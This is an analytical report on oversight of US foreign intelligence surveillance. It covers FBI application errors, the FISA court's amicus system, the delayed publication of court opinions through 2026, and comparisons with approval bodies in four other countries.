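The Justice Department's lawyers treated an error as material if it could have influenced the judge's finding of probable cause. Their *Supplemental Response to the Court's Order Dated April 3, 2020*, filed in July 2020, lists two material errors and 201 others. The lawyers maintained that none of these had invalidated an order. In October they reported two more material errors and four lesser ones.

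One application stated that the target had grown sympathetic to a particular terrorist group, but the witness had spoken only of radical Muslim causes. The difference matters because the judge must find that the target is an agent of a specific foreign power. The department's lawyers argued that the evidence was strong enough without this statement. In another case, the target had praised an organisation to provoke law enforcement officers, but the application mentioned only the praise.

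Most of the errors that the department considered immaterial were more than clerical mistakes. Of the 205 such errors in the final count, 42 were wrong dates and 38 were typing errors. The other 125 included 93 discrepancies with the source document. For example, one application said that a target had traveled to the country under suspicion, but the file named a country on another continent.

An FBI lawyer swore that the 29 applications contained more than 6,700 factual assertions, according to the Jacksonville Free Press. By that count, about 3% of the assertions were wrong, and fewer than one in a thousand were materially wrong. But a judge rules on whole applications, and the four material errors appeared in three of the 29, or about one in ten.

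The department's test of materiality is reasonable, but the lawyers who applied it worked in the office that had submitted the applications. FBI field staff were even more lenient. In 30 instances, they told the auditors that something was not an error, but the department's lawyers later reported it to the court as one. Field staff dismissed as "subjective" one omission that the lawyers eventually judged material.

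Several newspapers took the July figures as evidence that the Page case was unusual. emptywheel's *DOJ's Accounting of Its FISA Errors Cannot Be Compared* (2020) objected that the two sets of findings are not comparable. The objection is sound because the inspectors in the Page case searched for facts the FBI had left out, whereas a Woods File supports only the facts an agent chose to include. Five of the seven problems in the first Page application were omissions, which a perfect Woods File would not have revealed. The file also does not show whether an informant told the truth, since the agent only has to document that the informant made the claim.

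The final report, DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021), concluded that the FBI had not met its own standard of accuracy, mainly because of weak supervision. Most supervisors recorded their checks only with a signature, so the auditors could not tell whether they had read the files. The auditors also criticised the FBI and the Justice Department for public statements that seemed to tolerate error.

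Earlier internal reviews should have alerted the FBI. They had found about 390 problems in 39 of 42 applications from the same eight offices, even though the offices knew in advance which applications the reviewers would check and had time to gather documents. No report classed any of these problems as material, and nobody at FBI headquarters analysed the results as a whole.

### What 29 applications can establish

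The auditors chose the 29 applications by judgment, not at random, so their results can't be used to calculate an error rate for the FBI's other applications. Even if a random sample of 29 had included three applications with a material error, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between about 2% and 27%. Some of the 29 also concerned the same target and repeated the same mistakes, so they provide less information than 29 separate cases would. The pandemic stopped the auditors from adding more applications or studying renewals in depth.

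The sample shows that the problem went beyond one politically charged case. The auditors found unsupported claims at all eight offices, in both terrorism and spying investigations. They did not try to determine whether the judges would have refused any of the applications, nor did they look for omitted evidence. The Justice Department began its own reviews for omissions in May 2020 and covered 42 applications in the six months to February 2021.

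### The court's orders

On 17 December 2019, eight days after the Page review came out, the court publicly ordered the government to explain how it would ensure that FBI applications "accurately and completely" reflected the material information the bureau held. The FBI's director had already ordered more than 40 changes, 12 of them to the application process. An outside lawyer appointed by the court to assess the plans found them insufficient, and the government agreed to do more. In March 2020 the court demanded further information on procedures, training and oversight.

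Four days after Horowitz's audit memorandum, the court ordered the government to assess all 29 applications for material errors, explain its reasoning, and report every two months on the state of the Woods Files. It had also demanded a written account of who could still see the information collected on Page.

The most useful change was that, since July 2021, the field agent has normally sworn to the facts instead of an official at FBI headquarters, who usually lacked close knowledge of the case. Supervisors must now also check every factual claim against the document that supports it, and confirm that the Justice Department's lawyers have received any information that might cast doubt on the application. This last duty addresses the kind of omission that misled the judges in the Page case, but it still depends on agents recognising which facts weaken their application.

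The court also relied on the government to tell it whether the corrective measures were working. In November 2020 the government reported that the FBI had accounted for all of its roughly 7,100 Woods Files, but did not say how many the field offices had to reassemble. DOJ OIG counted at least 179 reassembled files, in addition to the four its auditors had found missing, and concluded that the court had not received precise enough information to judge the FBI's compliance.

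### Misled judges and deferential ones

A judge is deferential if she accepts a claim despite a weakness she can see and could ask about. If the applicant has hidden the weakness, even a careful judge may approve the application. False statements that an audit finds in approved applications are therefore evidence about the applicant, and are evidence about the judge only if the application itself gave her reason for doubt.

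Most of the errors in the Page applications were hidden from the judges. Even careful reading would not have revealed that Steele's main source had contradicted the reports. But the judges could see some grounds for doubt, including a footnote stating that a client had hired Steele to research Trump's ties to Russia and that the FBI "speculates" the client wanted material to discredit the campaign. They could also have asked which criminal proceedings had used Steele's earlier reports, and a truthful answer would have been none. DOJ OIG oversees the Justice Department, not the courts, so it did not assess how closely the four judges questioned the evidence.

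Targets can seldom correct the record afterwards, because most never learn of the surveillance. Even if prosecutors use the evidence and notify the defendant, the Attorney General can ask the trial judge to examine the application in private. A defendant who cannot read the application would struggle to identify false statements in it. Page knew of his surveillance only because it became a national controversy, and his public statements about helping US agencies did not lead to a correction before the last renewal.

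The court's conduct over the long run is stronger evidence that it deferred to the government than any single approval is. The court had known since 2000 that FBI agents sometimes swore to false statements. The bureau's remedy was the Woods Files, and for almost two decades the court apparently accepted the agents' and supervisors' signatures as sufficient. It has few staff and could not have checked every file. However, it could order the government to examine a few dozen applications and report the errors. It did so in April 2020, but only after an inspector general had looked in the files.

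## What outside lawyers changed

In 2015, after Snowden's leaks, Congress created a pool of outside lawyers so that the court's judges would sometimes hear the case for privacy as well as the case for surveillance. Four judges later approved the surveillance of Carter Page without hearing anyone argue against it. According to Chin, in *Introducing Independence to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court*, the Page applications did not fit any category of case for which Congress had intended the outside lawyers.

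### The advocate Congress rejected and the amicus it created

The most ambitious proposals after the leaks would have set up a permanent office to oppose the government in court. Patel and Koreh's *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts* describes bills from 2013 that would have let the office join cases, demand evidence, ask judges to reconsider old orders, and appeal.

The idea failed because of two objections. In March 2014 the Congressional Research Service doubted that the Constitution allows someone with no personal stake in a case to appeal the ruling. Judge Bates, who had ruled against the NSA's upstream rules in 2011, also wrote to Congress, saying he spoke for his fellow FISA judges. Lawyers in a one-sided hearing have a special duty to disclose facts that hurt their own case, and Bates feared that agencies would tell the court less if an adversary could hear it too. The court's history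 gives this argument only limited support, because agencies had repeatedly misinformed the judges when no adversary was present.

Congress settled for the amicus in the 2015 law. The court must appoint one if it thinks a case presents "a novel or significant interpretation of the law", unless it finds that an appointment is "not appropriate". It does not have to explain that finding. It may also appoint an amicus in any other case, for example to get technical advice. The courts must keep a pool of at least five people for the mandatory appointments, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024), and each must be eligible for access to secret material.

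The judge decides whether to hear from an amicus at all and can restrict the amicus to particular questions. Within the limits of national security, the amicus may see the applications, earlier rulings and other papers that the judge considers relevant. Unlike a company that contests an order, an amicus is not a party to the case and cannot appeal. If the judge sides with the government, the matter usually reaches the Court of Review only if the judge refers it there.

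### How often the court asked for a second view

The court and the Court of Review made 17 appointments in 13 cases between June 2015 and early 2020, by Patel and Koreh's count. Between 1979 and Snowden's leaks, they are known to have accepted only two amicus briefs, both in the 2002 appeal over the "wall". The number of appointments exaggerates the increase, because the courts count each person and each stage of a case separately. Two disputes that went through both courts account for eight of the nine appointments in 2018. The courts made none in 2017, and that December the defence lawyer John Cline resigned from the pool after more than two years without a case.

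Patel and Koreh also examine three rulings for which they would have expected an amicus. In June 2015, the law behind the bulk collection of phone records had expired shortly before Congress passed its replacement, and the government asked the court to ignore the gap. Judge Dennis Saylor accepted that the question was novel or significant, but held that an amicus was "not appropriate" because the answer was obvious. Patel and Koreh object that Congress had told judges to consider whether a question was novel or significant and had not mentioned difficulty.

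In December 2015 Judge Thomas Hogan issued the first ruling on the new system for phone records. The government now had to request records with a "specific selection term". Civil liberties groups had warned that a loose reading of this phrase could cover everyone who stayed at a Las Vegas hotel on a given date. Hogan apparently did not consider asking an amicus what the phrase meant.

The third ruling is the hardest to defend. In 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer learned that NSA analysts had been searching upstream data for Americans, in breach of rules the agency had adopted after Bates's 2011 decision. She criticised the government's "lack of candor" and held up the yearly approval for months. The NSA then stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a target. In April 2017 Collyer approved the programme and lifted the ban on searching upstream data for Americans, even though that data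 would still include some purely domestic messages. She did not appoint an amicus or make the finding the law requires when a judge declines to appoint one.

Patel and Koreh found no published case in which an amicus had taken part in an application to monitor one person. So the court's everyday work seems to have stayed as one-sided as before, at least until 2021.

### What amici asked for and what they got

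Several of the 13 cases were about public access to the court's rulings. In six others, about surveillance or the accuracy of applications, Patel and Koreh could tell what the amici wanted and how the judges responded.

| Year and amicus | What the amicus sought | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2015, Kenneth Cuccinelli, former attorney general of Virginia | An end to bulk collection of phone records, without a transition period | Rejected |
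| 2015, Preston Burton, defence lawyer | Closer questioning of the government's plans for its old phone records | The court let the government keep the records and did not discuss Burton's arguments |
| 2015, Amy Jeffress, former federal prosecutor | Written reasons for the FBI's US-person queries | Rejected, but the court ordered reports on some queries |
| 2016, Marc Zwillinger, privacy lawyer | Probable cause before the government records digits that a caller keys in after the call connects | Rejected by the Court of Review |
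| 2018, Jeffress, Jonathan Cedarbaum and John Cella | Written reasons for US-person queries, a record of the search terms, and a separate constitutional test for queries | The court required the reasons and the record but rejected the separate test |
| 2020, David Kris, former Justice Department official | Field agents to swear to applications, reports on disciplinary cases, and more audits | The court adopted the first two proposals in some form but did not order more audits |

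The amici opposed the government on at least one point in all six cases, but won changes to the government's rules only in 2018 and 2020. Both times, evidence of serious misconduct had already come out, first the FBI's improper queries and then the errors about Page. Patel and Koreh likewise conclude that the courts forced changes only after overwhelming evidence of violations, and that most of these changes were modest.

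Zwillinger's case also shows that one-sided hearings cannot be the whole reason the FISC and the open courts disagree. The digits in question may be an extension number or a bank password. Federal courts handling criminal cases had uniformly refused to treat them as mere dialling data, which the government can collect without a warrant. The Court of Review knew this and heard the opposing argument from Zwillinger, who had once represented Yahoo before it. It still allowed the collection, provided that investigators made no use of the passwords and similar content. The judges relied on their own earlier ruling that foreign intelligence surveillance does not need a warrant.

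### The same request in 2015 and 2018

In 2015 an FBI agent could search Section 702 data for information about an American without writing down why, while analysts at the NSA and CIA had to give a reason. The court appointed Jeffress to advise on the FBI's rules. She argued that the Fourth Amendment required a separate justification for each query, but that a written statement of reasons would be enough, and she did not ask for warrants. She told Judge Hogan that she did not see herself as a privacy advocate in the broad sense.

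Hogan rejected this. FISA allowed the FBI to keep evidence of ordinary crimes that it came across, and he thought it would be strained to read the law as forbidding searches for such evidence. He also believed these searches "rarely, if ever" turned up Section 702 intelligence. To test that belief, he ordered the FBI to report every case in which an agent looking for something other than foreign intelligence received and read information about an American.

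According to Lawfare, the government again sought approval for the FBI's rules in 2018, and the court extended its review so that three amici could take part. By then the judges knew of at least 78,475 improper queries in 2017 and 2018. About nine-tenths came from a single search that the FBI ran in March 2017 against the advice of its own general counsel, using 70,000 identifiers linked to people with access to FBI buildings and computers.

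The amici repeated the request for written reasons, and this time the court agreed. In October, Judge Boasberg held that the FBI's procedures, as agents were applying them, violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment. But he refused to treat each query as a separate search under the Constitution, which according to Patel and Koreh ruled out any argument for a warrant. He also took no action against batch jobs, though he suggested they conflicted with the FBI's own rules.

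The amici had also compromised. They first wanted agents to write down their reasons before searching, but said at the hearing that it would be adequate to do so before reading the messages the search returned. An agent looking for a Boston engineer's emails could then still see whom the engineer had been writing to, and when, without giving a reason.

The amici won most clearly on record-keeping. A law passed earlier in 2018 required a record of every search term that identified an American. The FBI recorded all its search terms but did not mark which ones identified Americans, so nobody could count those terms. The government argued that Congress knew about the limits of the FBI's computers and had not meant to impose a new duty. The amici replied that Congress had imposed the duty and had separately asked an inspector to study how the FBI carried it out. Boasberg thought the amici had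 "the better of the exchange" and ordered the FBI to correct its procedures.

The government appealed, and the same three amici appeared before the Court of Review. In July 2019 its judges agreed that written reasons would help auditors and might make agents think harder. But they called the duty a "ministerial procedure" that an agent might fulfil with one sentence or by ticking a box. Patel and Koreh doubted that such a light requirement would change much. The FBI's improper batch jobs continued on a large scale into 2021, which suggests that they were right.

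### Appointment by default since 2024

The 2024 law that tightened the FBI's query rules also requires the court to appoint at least one amicus from the pool whenever it reviews a Section 702 certification, whether or not the judge sees a new legal question. The court can decline only if it finds that an appointment is not appropriate or would probably cause undue delay. In 2024 the two courts made seven appointments, which went to five people, and never made such a finding, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts.

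Critics say the same law weakened the amici in other ways. Goitein (2026), in *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein*, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the law restricts the issues they may address and favours former government personnel in their selection. When Patel and Koreh wrote, former senior national security officials already filled three of the pool's five places. Two of these officials, Jeffress and Kris, were among the five people appointed in 2024. Patel and Koreh do not question these lawyers' ability, but they worry that former officials will tend to assume that most FISA surveillance is constitutional, which many civil liberties lawyers dispute.

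The case for these limits rests mainly on speed and secrecy. The court has at most 60 days to rule on a certification, so an amicus with a few set questions is more likely to finish a useful brief in time. Former officials often have clearances already and know how the agencies work. Bates warned in 2014 that an independent opponent would make agencies less forthcoming and slow the court down, which also favours a confined role and lawyers whom the agencies trust. There is evidence against his claim about delay. Chin interviewed six current and former amici, two former FISA judges and three former senior government lawyers, and concluded that amici had not substantially interfered with the timely collection of intelligence.

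Outside lawyers had a confined role in the review that ended in March 2025. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court appointed Jeffress and Kirby Mayo on 21 January to help it examine the yearly certifications. They had three weeks to write their brief, and the judge ruled on the last permitted day. The judge asked them whether a new legal definition concerning the drug trade covered certain activities, whether the agencies' rules were adequate if it did, and what limits would cure any defect. They could therefore propose remedies as well as raise objections. But none of the questions concerned the NSA searches under Executive Order 12333, although the same judge was pressing the government for better answers about those searches.

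### The drug-trafficking rules of 2025

Jeffress and Mayo were already advising the same judge on the first Section 702 certification devoted mainly to the drug trade. The certification relied on a definition Congress had added in 2024, which counts information as foreign intelligence if it "relates to" the country's ability to protect itself against international drug trafficking. If the information concerns an American, it must be "necessary" to that ability.

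On 20 February 2025 the court held that the NSA's and CIA's proposed rules for keeping, sharing and searching messages violated both FISA and the Fourth Amendment. The rules did not include the stricter test of whether information is necessary for fighting the drug trade, rather than merely related to it. For example, if a trafficker in Mexico writes to a cousin in Ohio, and the cousin mentions a neighbour's addiction, the message may relate to the drug trade, but the neighbour's name is hardly necessary for fighting it.

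The judge had approved similar rules for the older certifications five months earlier, and explained in March why the new one was different. Most of the older surveillance was aimed at information about foreign powers and their agents. The new certification allowed the NSA to target any foreigner abroad who was likely to have or send information about the drugs it covered, and some of the government's examples had no link to a foreign power. The judge thought it "virtually guaranteed" that many of the messages collected would contain no foreign intelligence, and that some of these would concern Americans. The surveillance would also pick up more evidence of ordinary drug crime. The FBI could not search the raw messages, but the NSA and CIA could pass such evidence to it.

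The government added the stricter test, and the court approved the certification in April. ODNI (2025) says the February ruling rested on "narrow grounds". That is fair because the court accepted the rest of the package and the range of targets stayed as broad as before. The protection for Americans now depends on how analysts apply the word "necessary".

ODNI's account does not mention the amici, and the outcome alone does not show how much they contributed. A judge comparing the agencies' rules with the statute could have noticed the missing word without help. But the amici had been working on the certification for two months, and checking whether its rules matched the statute was the kind of task Congress had created them to do.

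### Whether the amici changed the results

Jeffress's two attempts to get written reasons come closest to an experiment. The lawyer, the request and the main constitutional argument were the same in 2015 and 2018, but by 2018 the court had learned of the FBI's violations. The judge had also changed, and Congress had passed a new law on queries, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the violations. It still suggests that proof of misconduct persuaded the court more than having an opponent did. Bates in 2011 and Collyer in 2017 had such proof and obtained larger changes to NSA surveillance without any amicus.

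Amici probably made more difference when the dispute was about the wording of a statute. In the dispute over the FBI's records, the government read the statute in a way that suited its computer systems, but the judge preferred the amici's answer. Boasberg also agreed with them in 2018 that a new limit on collecting messages that merely mention a target applied to data from internet companies as well as to upstream collection. He might have reached both conclusions without them, but the Court of Review's 2002 ruling shows how a government argument can succeed when nobody argues the other side.

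Some effects do not appear in any ruling. Hogan rejected Jeffress's proposal in 2015 but ordered reports to check the assumption behind his decision. Patel and Koreh consider this order critical to Jeffress's later success. They also mention a few cases in which the government withdrew or changed an application after hearing that the court might appoint an amicus. The government may have expected to lose or wanted to avoid the delay. There were no such cases in 2024.

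Under the 2015 rule, judges who appointed an amicus had usually already seen a difficulty in the case. An amicus's successes in those cases are therefore little evidence of what would happen in cases that seem easy. If judges do drift toward deference, they will see fewer difficulties and ask for less help, as Saylor did when he thought only one answer was reasonable. The 2024 rule removes this problem for certifications, though judges can still leave out a question that no longer troubles them. The problem remains for applications to monitor individuals, unless a judge recognises a new point of law or chooses to appoint an amicus anyway.

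Chin would replace the occasional amicus with a permanent special advocate, who would oppose the government and also audit applications after the court had approved them. Sweden's privacy representatives are a partial precedent for a permanent role. The audits are more original, because they would cover the individual cases that amici seldom see. But to catch errors like those about Page, the advocate would need access to the FBI's own files.

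## What publication of opinions changed

An amicus can argue to a judge that the government has misread the law, but only if the judge appoints one. Once an opinion is public, anybody can make the same argument, though by then the ruling has taken effect and officials have blacked out parts of the text.

### What outsiders could argue before and after the leaks

Until June 2013, the public could read the surveillance act, the yearly totals of applications and six opinions from the court's 35 years. None of the six revealed that the court had interpreted the word "relevant" so broadly that it covered nearly every phone call. Senator Wyden could read secret rulings as a member of the intelligence committee. He had warned since 2011 that officials were relying on an interpretation of the 2001 law that would shock the public, but secrecy rules prevented him from describing it.

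Lawsuits failed because the plaintiffs lacked the same information. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 by five votes to four because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who brought it, represented by the ACLU, could not show that the government was monitoring them or was certain to do so. Four months later the leaked Verizon order gave the ACLU the proof it needed for its successful challenge to a different programme, the bulk collection of phone records.

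The leaks also helped defendants. The government had assured the Supreme Court that prosecutors would tell defendants about evidence derived from Section 702, but prosecutors had not been doing so. They began sending notices in late 2013, amid the controversy over the leaks. One went to Hasbajrami, who could not otherwise have challenged the searches for his emails.

The FISC did not explain in the Verizon order why the records were relevant. The public learned the court's reasoning only when the government declassified opinions over the following months. It is therefore hard to say how much of the later reform was due to the opinions and how much to the leak. The opinions probably mattered most in the appeals court, which could examine the FISC's arguments one at a time and reject them.

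There is less evidence that publication changed how the FISC's own judges decide cases. After the leak, Judge Eagan justified the phone programme far more fully than Judge Howard had in 2006, but she reached the same result. Other judges had written long, careful opinions while the programmes were still secret. Publication mainly let Congress and other courts respond to the FISC's reasoning, and they, rather than the FISC, stopped the bulk collection of phone records.

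### The duty to publish

Congress made publication a legal duty in 2015, in the same law that ended the bulk phone programme. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* requires the Director of National Intelligence, in consultation with the Attorney General, to review every decision, order or opinion of the FISC or the Court of Review that contains "a significant construction or interpretation of any provision of law". The director must then make each one public "to the greatest extent practicable". An order to wiretap the suspect in Chicago would normally stay secret, because it applies settled law to one person. The duty would cover a ruling that filtering search results counts as a query, because that ruling interprets the law.

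The director may publish a significant ruling in redacted form, or withhold the whole text if this is necessary to protect national security or properly classified sources and methods. To withhold it, the director must publish an unclassified statement by the Attorney General that summarises the court's interpretation and, as far as security allows, the context in which the issue arose. The statement must specify that the Attorney General prepared it and that it is not part of the court's opinion.

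For almost nine years this duty had no time limit. The FISC's April 2022 opinion on the FBI's improper searches came out 13 months after the judge issued it. In April 2024 Congress required officials to finish each review as soon as practicable, and within 180 days of starting it. The statute counts the 180 days from the start of the review, although press reports often count them from the ruling. It sets no date by which the review must start, so an office that waited two months to begin would have a deadline two months later. The section contains no penalty for lateness and no exception for rulings under appeal.

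The court has a smaller role. Under its rules, a judge may propose publishing an opinion and the presiding judge may order its publication, but the court may first send the text to the executive branch for redaction.

Congressional committees see the opinions sooner. Since 2008 the Attorney General has had to send them the court's significant rulings within 45 days. But members who read a classified ruling can't discuss its contents in public, as Wyden found in 2011.

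### Older opinions and the First Amendment

The 2015 law does not clearly cover opinions the court issued before Congress passed it. In October 2016 the ACLU asked the FISC to release its significant rulings from earlier years, hoping among other things to find the legal basis for an alleged programme in which Yahoo scanned its customers' emails. It had filed a narrower request in 2013 for the opinions on bulk collection. Both requests relied on the First Amendment, which the Supreme Court has held gives the public a right to attend criminal trials and some other proceedings.

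Courts decide whether this right applies by asking whether the public has traditionally had access to that kind of proceeding and whether access helps the proceeding work well. When the ACLU sought FISC rulings in 2007, Judge Bates answered no to both. The court had always worked in secret, and he thought opening its records could damage national security.

Whether the public has a right to read the FISC's opinions depends largely on which tradition one applies. If it is the FISC's own, the public loses, because that court has always been closed. The ACLU argued that the relevant tradition is that of judicial opinions interpreting the law, which American courts have always published. This seems the better comparison for a ruling on what a statute means, since such a ruling can affect people who have nothing to do with the case. It is much less persuasive for an order that names a target.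 Even if the right exists, it is qualified, and the government could still black out passages if it showed a strong enough reason.

No higher court has settled the question. In November 2017 the FISC's judges decided by six votes to five that the ACLU was entitled to bring its claim, and the Court of Review agreed the following year. But in 2020 both courts concluded that Congress had given them no power to decide the claim. The ACLU asked the Supreme Court to review the case, and the government argued that the justices had no power to do so either. In November 2021 the Supreme Court declined to take the case. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissented, objecting that on the government's view no court could decide whether the right exists.

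Officials have still released many of the older opinions, some after lawsuits under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request an agency's records. But the public's access to the court's reasoning depends on ordinary statutes, which Congress can change and officials can be slow to obey.

### The opinion that came out on time

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence published the FISC's opinion of 18 March 2025 on 12 September that year, 178 days after the ruling, so it met the limit whichever way one counts. ODNI (2025) said it had consulted the Justice Department, the FBI, the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center about what to redact. Many redactions covered details of particular targets, techniques and technology, and the office said it was releasing the legal analysis.

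In its announcement, the office reported the judge's view that the FBI's record on queries seemed to be improving, but it did not mention the judge's dissatisfaction with the government's explanation of certain NSA searches. Readers could find that in the opinion. If the director had withheld the opinion and issued only the Attorney General's summary, readers would have had to rely on the government to mention the judge's dissatisfaction.

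### The opinion that did not

The ruling of 17 March 2026, in which the judge objected to the agencies' filtering tools, was still unpublished on 30 April. That day, a senator asked the Senate to pass a bill giving the administration two more weeks to release it, arguing that this was "more than enough time to carefully redact a single document" (congress.wiki, 2026).

As part of the deal to extend Section 702 for 45 days, Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, who lead the Senate intelligence committee, sent the administration a letter saying they expected it to publish the opinion within 15 days. Senator Ron Wyden's office printed the text in *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*. The letter had no legal force, and the administration missed the deadline. Demand Progress' *Trump Admin Misses Friday Deadline to Declassify Alarming FISA Court Opinion*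 (2026) concluded that the only possible reason was to cover up wrongdoing, but the missed deadline alone cannot prove that.

| Date in 2026 | Significance |
|---|---|
| 15 May | End of the 15 days that Cotton and Warner allowed |
| 13 September | 180 days after the ruling |
| 28 October | 180 days after Cotton and Warner wrote that the review was under way |
| 24 November | EPIC sues for the opinion |

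The legal deadline depends on when officials began their review, which they have not said. Most critics use 13 September, which is correct only if the review began on the day of the ruling. Baratta (2026), in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, reported eleven days after that date that the deadline had been missed, and EPIC also uses 13 September.

In their letter, which *Wyden Statement on Trump Administration Ignoring Request from Senate Intelligence Committee Leadership* dates to 1 May, Cotton and Warner wrote that the two offices were "currently conducting" the review. Unless the senators were mistaken, the 180 days ended no later than 28 October. The administration could still have complied by invoking the national security waiver, but it would then have had to publish the Attorney General's summary, and no published summary has been found.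 The government therefore appears to have broken the statute, though perhaps six weeks later than its critics say.

EPIC had asked for the opinion on 7 October under the Freedom of Information Act. Rijo, citing the complaint, reports that the intelligence office agreed on 15 October to fast-track the request but did not answer EPIC's enquiries of 30 October and 16 November. EPIC sued in the federal district court in Washington on 24 November. That court can order an agency to release records, but the act exempts properly classified information, so EPIC could win and still receive a heavily redacted text. The suit would at least oblige the government to justify what it withholds.

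The opinion was still secret on 4 December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*.

### The missing explanation

The administration has given no public reason for the delay. In *Senators, rights groups say Trump administration breaking law*, Starks (2026) reports that Attorney General Todd Blanche had promised lawmakers to declassify the opinion by the statutory deadline. When Starks asked in October why this had not happened, neither the intelligence office nor the Justice Department immediately responded.

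Turnover among directors may explain some of the delay. Tulsi Gabbard led the intelligence office when the court ruled, Bill Pulte followed as acting director, and Jay Clayton now holds the post. Warner's spokesperson told Starks that neither Gabbard nor Pulte had responded to the senators, but that Warner expected Clayton to release the opinion. A change of director might hold up a sensitive decision for some weeks, but it is a poor explanation for a delay of almost nine months, since the staff who prepare redactions had finished a similar opinion in under six months the year before.

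The government's appeal is another possible reason, since its lawyers may prefer not to publish a ruling they hope to overturn. In a speech printed in the Congressional Record, a senator complained that the administration was appealing the ruling instead of telling Americans what deficiencies the court had found. However, Congress did not exempt rulings under appeal from the duty to publish, and the agencies' rules depend on what the ruling means now.

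Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, offers a less charitable explanation, accusing the administration of breaking the law to hide its own misconduct. The evidence that it broke the law is good, but the evidence of its motive is circumstantial. The government released a broadly favourable opinion on time in 2025 and has held back a critical one in 2026, as one would expect if it were avoiding embarrassment. But two opinions are too few to establish a pattern, and the year before Congress voted on renewing the programme, the government published the April 2022 opinion, which was highly embarrassing to the FBI.

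### Who chooses the redactions

Whatever the motive in 2026, the arrangement lets officials protect themselves. If a judge finds that the FBI and NSA have misused a tool, the executive branch, which includes both agencies, decides when the public learns of it and in how much detail. ODNI also consulted the FBI and NSA, among other agencies, about redactions in 2025. A presidential order forbids officials to classify information to conceal violations of law or prevent embarrassment, and ODNI stated that it had checked for this in its review. But officials carried out that check themselves, and readers cannot verify it without seeing the redacted passages.

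The case for giving officials this control is that they know best what an adversary could learn from a text. A judge might see no harm in mentioning the month when a company began handing over messages. But a foreign intelligence service that had noticed its agents' plans failing since that month might identify the company and tell its agents to switch to another. ODNI argues that such disclosures let adversaries change their behaviour and avoid detection. A court can later order the release of a passage that officials wrongly withheld, but it cannot make published information secret again.

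This argument is strongest for facts about collection, such as the identity of the company that won its case in 2022. But even there, secrecy kept the public from judging whether Congress's 2024 rewrite of the definition of a provider was broader than necessary, because the government would not reveal which service the old definition had left out.

The argument seems weaker for the March 2026 ruling, at least as a reason to withhold all of it. The filters sort messages that the agencies have already collected, so knowing how the filters work would not help a foreign target avoid collection. Newspapers have described the judge's objection in general terms, and the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board have published an account of the FBI's older filter. The opinion may well contain other facts that deserve protection, but the statute lets officials black those out and release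 the rest.

Publishing an opinion late can also do much of the harm of keeping it secret, because opponents of a programme have their best chance to use the opinion before Congress votes. In June 2026 Wyden (2026) urged other senators to read a classified letter, held in the Senate's secure office, in which he described the ruling. As he had 15 years earlier, he was warning about a secret ruling that he could not describe in public. In October he and Senator Adam Schiff told the administration that lawmakers "must be able to discuss these abuses openly" while they debate the programme's future, Starks reports.

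Officials could still propose redactions, but the judge who wrote the opinion, who already knows the secret facts, could make the final decision on each one within a fixed time. Judges would probably still accept most claims about sources and methods, because they know less about intelligence than the agencies do. But they would be well placed to notice if a deletion hid only criticism they had written.

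## How approval bodies in other countries compare

The Netherlands, Canada, the United Kingdom and Sweden also have bodies that approve intelligence surveillance in private. Some have features that the FISC lacks, such as a technical expert with a vote or a privacy representative at the hearings. All but the Swedish body publish how often they refuse requests.

### Who decides, and how often they refuse

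The Dutch board (TIB) reviews requests from the civilian and military intelligence services to use intrusive powers such as phone taps and hacking. A minister approves each request first. The board then assesses whether the measure is necessary and proportionate, whether a milder one would do, and whether it is as narrowly targeted as possible. Approval normally lasts three months, so a three-year operation comes before the board about a dozen times.

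Canada's Intelligence Commissioner reviews much broader permissions, most of which last up to a year, according to Lux Ex Umbra's *What the overseer saw* (2026). One permission can cover a programme of foreign intelligence collection, or the kinds of otherwise illegal act that undercover agents may commit. The commissioner decides only whether the minister's written reasons for the activity are reasonable, without making a fresh judgment about whether it is justified.

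In Britain, a 2016 law gave senior judges, called Judicial Commissioners, the task of approving warrants for the intelligence agencies and the police. They too review somebody else's decision. If one refuses, the applicant can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads their office, to reconsider.

Sweden's Foreign Intelligence Court decides which cables and radio traffic the signals intelligence agency may intercept and which search terms it may use. Each approval lasts up to six months.

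In all four countries a refusal is binding. The Canadian figures below are totals from the five-year record in the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *2025 Annual Report of the Intelligence Commissioner* (2026). The British total covers the kinds of application for which IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) gives the number of refusals.

| Body | Who decides | Who argues against the request | Requests | Refused or cut back |
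|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 2025 | Two members with judicial experience and a technical expert | Nobody | 4,615 | 206 (4.5%), of which 60 (1.3%) never won approval |
| Canada, 2021–2025 | One retired judge, part-time | Nobody | 58 | 1 refused and 8 approved in part (16% together) |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | A senior judge, serving or retired | Nobody | about 7,200 | 13 (0.2%) |
| Sweden | A judge and two specialist members | A privacy representative | Secret | Secret |

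### Why the Canadian commissioner looks so strict

Differences in the size of what they approve probably explain much of why the Canadian commissioner appears more than 80 times as strict as his British counterparts in the table. The one authorisation he cut back in 2025 had nine parts, and he refused one of them. If each part had a 2% chance of containing a fault, 2% of one-part warrants would be faulty, compared with about one in six nine-part packages.

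The bodies also count refusals differently. In 2024 the British commissioners asked for more information in 93 cases, and they approved most of these applications once the applicant had supplied it or revised the request. IPCO does not count such cases as refusals. The Dutch board records a request as unlawful even if the service later submits an acceptable version, as happened nearly 70% of the time. But the board can also ask questions before it rules, so neither count includes every objection.

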